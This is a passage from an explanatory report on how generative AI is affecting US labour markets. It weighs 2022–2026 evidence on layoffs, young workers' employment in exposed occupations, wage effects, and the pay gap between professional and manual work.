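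The 8 percent rate of leaving under slow adoption comes from a single survey, which can't show who left permanently. The model also doesn't track people as they age, although older workers are the most likely to leave.

The model's wage formula predicts that pay in the occupations where displaced workers find new jobs will be about 22 percent lower after the slow transition and 18 percent lower after the fast one. The fall is smaller after the fast transition only because more people have left the labour force and no longer compete for jobs. These figures show only the effect of crowding and leave out any extra demand for human work that AI might create.

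Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues are more optimistic about employment in *Labor, Despite AI*. In their simulation of 20 years of AI progress, which includes a 90 percent fall in adoption costs and a ninefold rise in exposure, long-run unemployment stays below 6.5 percent, partly because workers retrain. Twenty years is longer than either of Levy Yeyati's transitions, so the two results may be compatible. Low unemployment could also coexist with large pay losses.

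## Recent pay and employment data, 2020 to 2026

In Levy Yeyati's slow scenario, AI displaces about 4 million Americans a year at the peak. By late 2026, employers had attributed far fewer layoffs to AI, but employment studies are too imprecise to rule out considerably more displacement than employers report.

### The labour market in late 2026

Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026. Hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Two months earlier, in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, Berger (2026) saw growing evidence that the job market was regaining momentum.

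Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In the January 2026 survey, 7.4 million workers had lost jobs for all reasons over three years, or about 206,000 a month. The layoffs attributed to AI over three and a half years therefore equal about one month of job losses at that average rate.

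That count depends on what employers choose to announce. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or say nothing and stop replacing people who leave. Unemployment data by occupation don't depend on these announcements. According to SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, unemployment has risen across occupations, which suggests a generally softer job market rather than job losses caused by AI. Employment in coding-heavy occupations is still growing, though more slowly than before.

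### Young workers in exposed occupations

The clearest change since 2022 affects people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of firms, and divides occupations into fifths by AI exposure.

From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

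The shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer young people. Workers of all ages became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and among young workers this drop was at least as large in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. The decline in young workers' employment is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, with no similar decline where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

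It is unclear how much of this AI caused. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes evidence that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT and around when interest rates rose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their result barely changes when they account for interest rates, and that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

Education is harder to rule out. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths is 18 percentage points, but adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces it to 9. The smaller figure is right if something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, hurt graduates' prospects, while the larger is right if a high share of graduates simply shows that an occupation relies on the kind of knowledge AI can supply.

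The payroll sample may also exaggerate the national pattern. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll sample but 2.2 points in a large government survey, where the range ran from a 5.5-point shortfall to a 1.1-point advantage. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add in their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method.

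Similar gaps have opened without AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) applies today's exposure scores to government records from earlier downturns. Relative to older workers and less exposed industries, young people's employment in exposed industries fell by about 16 percent in the recent period, 15 percent around the 2001 recession and 18 percent around the 2008–09 recession. Exposed industries also cut older workers in those recessions, but their employment of older workers has held up since 2022.

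Whatever the cause, most of the people affected never had the job, so they are not displaced workers. They are like the girls who left school after their city's telephone exchange had switched to dialling. Mid-career developers have so far seen fewer openings for juniors, but no measurable fall in employment among people their age.

### How much displacement the studies could miss

Most studies that compare exposed and less exposed occupations find no clear difference in employment. That could mean there is no displacement, or that the estimates are too imprecise to detect it. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, March 2026, revised November) calculates how much displacement the results leave possible.

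They start from the time AI saves. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours and reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent. An hour of AI use thus saves roughly 0.36 hours. Meng and Chen assume that employment $L$ in an occupation responds in proportion to the share of working time that people spend using AI:

$$\Delta \ln L = -q \times \text{share of working time spent using AI}$$

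If employers turned all the saved time into fewer jobs, $q$ would be about 0.36, and an occupation that used AI for a tenth of its hours would lose about 3.5 percent of its jobs. Meng and Chen then repeat two published comparisons, by Yale's Budget Lab and by Chandar, and find the largest $q$ that fits each. The intervals are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Employment in exposed occupations relative to others | Largest $q$ that fits | $q$ if all saved time cut jobs |
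|---|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab, early 2022 to early 2026 | +1.3% (−5.0% to +7.6%) | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Chandar, late 2022 to early 2025 | +0.6% (−4.9% to +6.3%) | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Neither comparison rules out that employers cut employment by the full amount of time saved, though the Budget Lab result comes close. A version that removed earlier trends seemed to rule this out when it used 499 simulations. It no longer did after Meng and Chen ran nearly 2 million, and the upper limit settled at 0.38.

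Savings of 1.4 to 2.2 percent across 155.5 million jobs would amount to 2.2 to 3.4 million jobs, at least ten times the layoffs that companies have attributed to AI. The central estimates are slightly positive, so this is an upper limit, and there is no sign that losses this large have happened. The calculation also assumes that every occupation responds to AI use in the same way and that displacement in one doesn't affect employment in another. If displaced developers became electricians, exposed employment would fall while unexposed employment rose, and the gap between the two would overstate the number of jobs lost.

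### Which occupations people enter

No published study appears to record which occupations professionals have entered after losing a job to AI. Hiring patterns are compatible with a move into lower-paid work. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarizing a CNBC report in *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), notes that technology and professional services have been cutting staff while hotels, restaurants and health care have added most of the new jobs. But laid-off consultants may be looking for other consulting work while students take the restaurant jobs.

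The closest thing to a direct test is a brief note by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found no meaningful change in how likely workers were to switch between more and less exposed occupations. That counts against a large movement from office work into manual jobs, though their sample would miss many individual cases because it contains few firms with under ten employees. A developer who joined a small electrical contractor, for example, would probably disappear from the data.

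People who leave office work because they fear AI also need to be considered separately. They are not displaced, because their jobs still exist. They can keep their salary while they look for an apprenticeship, choose a trade that suits them, and stay in their current job if they find nothing. Their later pay would therefore overstate what laid-off colleagues could expect to earn. The 20 percent rise in young registered apprentices that Yoder reports may include some of these people, along with many who never had an office job.

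So far, few workers in exposed occupations seem to have resigned or been laid off. Resignations and layoffs both count as separations in payroll records, and separations have become less common in these occupations.

Young people may be adjusting by choosing different first jobs. In late 2022, 57 percent of workers aged 22 to 25 were in exposed occupations. Falling employment in those occupations took about 6 percentage points off the group's total employment, and growth in less exposed occupations added back about 4. Some of the jobs in less exposed occupations are manual, but a 22-year-old who takes one is giving up a possible career in software rather than leaving a job that pays $148,100.

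### A study linking AI to slower wage growth

AI could lower professionals' pay without displacing them, which would make the drop to manual pay smaller. *Study provides 'early evidence' that AI could be holding back US wage growth* (Hale, 2026) was one of the news reports in mid-September 2026 on research suggesting that AI was already holding wages back. The research is almost certainly *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a July paper from the investment firm Apollo. Its subtitle also contains the words "early evidence", and CNBC's report from the same day as Hale's names the paper.

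Edlich and Slok measure exposure by the share of an occupation's tasks that people have been seen doing with Anthropic's AI model, Claude. They call an occupation highly exposed if the share is at least half. Of the 321 occupations they could match to government wage data, 11 qualify, including computer programmers, customer service representatives and data entry keyers. They then estimate

$$\ln(\text{real wage}_{it}) = \beta\,(\text{after 2022}_t \times \text{exposure}_i) + \gamma_i + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

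for each occupation $i$ and year $t$ from 2015 to 2025. As in the equation for Pennsylvania's displaced workers, the remaining terms capture permanent differences, changes that affect all occupations and what the equation can't explain. The estimate of $\beta$ is −0.067, which Edlich and Slok describe as real wage growth 6.7 percent slower in highly exposed occupations. This is a total for the period after 2022, not an annual rate. They find no significant effect on employment.

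The size of the effect is doubtful. It shrinks to 1.9 percent if the cut-off for high exposure is 40 percent of tasks, and to a statistically insignificant 1.7 percent if the cut-off is 60 percent. Edlich and Slok write that the main result lies between these two, but it is more than three times as large as either.

A likely explanation is that the main estimate doesn't use the cut-off. The paper gives a separate result for blue-collar work, although none of the 11 highly exposed occupations is blue-collar. That result requires the full exposure score, from 0 to 1. If the main estimate also uses the full score, 6.7 percent is the difference between an occupation that uses AI for every task and one that never uses it. The 11 occupations score about 0.47 higher than the rest on average, so their wages would have fallen behind by only about 3 percent.

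The paper's appendix shows an even smaller difference. Between 2022 and 2024, real pay fell by an average of 0.9 percent in the 11 highly exposed occupations and rose by 0.4 percent in the others. Pay rose in four of the 11, including customer service, which employs nearly half of the group's workers. When each occupation is weighted by its number of workers, real pay in the group rose by about 0.8 percent.

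The wage data also make it hard to tell when a change began. Each year's figures combine three years of replies, so about half of the replies behind the 2023 to 2025 figures describe pay before ChatGPT's release. This should make an effect of AI harder to see, and some of the measured decline may predate the technology.

Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute told CNBC that the sample was too small to be convincing, according to 凤凰网. He also said that if AI makes software cheaper, companies may spend the savings elsewhere and raise other people's pay. Workers exposed to AI would then fall behind even if their own pay did not fall. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) suggests that some of the gap could come from data centre construction pushing up pay for electricians and builders.

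The effect on professionals looks small. Edlich and Slok estimate it at about 4 percent for management and professional occupations, and find no statistically significant effect in the best-paid quarter of occupations. If average professional pay fell by 4 percent and manual pay stayed the same, the ratio of professional to manual pay would fall from 2.15 to 2.06.

The estimate for blue-collar work is a fall of 38 percent, with a margin of error larger than that. It therefore doesn't show whether manual pay rose or fell, although Fortune (2026) reports it as no effect at all.

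### Advertised pay and starting pay

According to Smith (2026), however, the consulting firm PwC found that employers' job advertisements offer 62 percent more for roles that ask for AI skills by name. This figure covers a small group of jobs and is of little use for estimating what a laid-off bookkeeper could earn in bookkeeping. It also compares different jobs, and many roles that ask for AI skills would pay well anyway.

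Edlich and Slok summarise a second, more relevant PwC finding that advertised pay has grown considerably faster in roles where AI supports human expertise than in roles where AI lets less skilled people do the work. This fits Autor and Thompson's argument about expert and simple tasks. Both kinds of role can be highly exposed to AI, so an average across exposed jobs may hide gains in one and losses in the other.

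Jobs exposed to AI were better paid to begin with. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025) finds that exposure predicts slightly higher wages. This is a comparison of pay levels across jobs, so it doesn't show that AI raised anyone's wage.

Payroll records are better evidence than advertisements because they show what employers actually pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no clear relationship between exposure to AI and real starting pay among young new hires. Among older new hires, starting pay rose slightly faster in exposed jobs than in other jobs, but people who stayed with the same employer got slightly smaller raises in exposed jobs. These figures suggest that AI has so far changed who gets hired more than it has changed pay, though they leave out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a developer's income.

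### Why low wages rose after 2020

After the pandemic, wages grew faster for low-paid workers than for everyone else. Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023), in *The Unexpected Compression*, estimate that this reversed roughly a third of the increase since 1980 in the gap between high and low wages. The pay advantage of a university degree also shrank.

Low wages rose because employers were competing for workers. Employers had more vacancies than they could fill, and unusually large numbers of young people without degrees left low-paying employers for better-paying ones, so firms had to raise pay to keep their staff. Low wages rose more in states where workers were harder to find.

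Displaced professionals who moved into manual jobs would push pay down by adding to the supply of workers. In the supply-and-demand formula, with an elasticity of 1 and no change in demand, pay rises by about 5 percent if the manual workforce shrinks by 5 percent, and falls by 10 percent with the 11 percent inflow considered earlier. The years after 2020 show that manual pay can rise quickly when workers are scarce. This is encouraging for people already in those jobs, but it gives little reason to expect similar raises if a large group joins them.

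### Is manual pay rising fast enough?

Edlich and Slok's appendix lists changes in real pay for individual occupations between 2022 and 2024.

| Manual occupation | Change in real pay | Cognitive occupation | Change in real pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare workers | +4.4% | Lawyers | +4.0% |
| Restaurant cooks | +3.6% | Registered nurses | +3.0% |
| Construction labourers | +3.0% | Customer service representatives | +2.6% |
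| Roofers | +2.5% | Software developers | +1.3% |
| Heating and cooling mechanics | +1.6% | Accountants and auditors | +0.4% |
| Plumbers | −0.1% | Computer programmers | −6.1% |

Construction labourers' pay grew by about 1.5 percent a year, faster than the long-run American average of 0.9 percent. Even if newcomers earned as much as other labourers, a developer who became a labourer would need labourers' pay to rise by 185 percent to match their old pay. That would take about 71 years at 1.5 percent a year. If all manual pay grew that fast, the average professional who took an average manual job would need about 52 years to return to their old pay.

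The target for the average wage is much easier to reach. If 5 percent of all workers moved, manual pay would need to rise 12 percent. That would take about eight years at the same rate, provided the newcomers did not slow pay growth.

More recent figures are less encouraging. Real wages and salaries fell by 0.4 percent in the year to June 2026, according to 凤凰网. This figure is from the Employment Cost Index, which holds the mix of jobs fixed, so a shift towards low-paid work doesn't explain the fall. The index combines cognitive and manual jobs, so some trades may have done much better. Labour's share of output in non-farm business also fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947.

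Data centres are the most likely source of faster growth in the trades. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment connected with them is 319,000 jobs above trend, more than all the layoffs companies have attributed to AI. The pay figures in the table stop in May 2024 and include survey responses from several earlier years, so they would miss most of a recent rise in pay.

Even a large rise in electricians' pay would leave most of a developer's wage loss in place. If demand from data centres raised electricians' average pay by 20 percent, from $34.37 to $41.24 an hour, a developer who retrained and reached that average would still earn 42 percent less than before. A new apprentice would earn even less, and might finish training after the construction boom had ended. The payroll clerk from the earlier examples would earn 44 percent more than before at the higher average.
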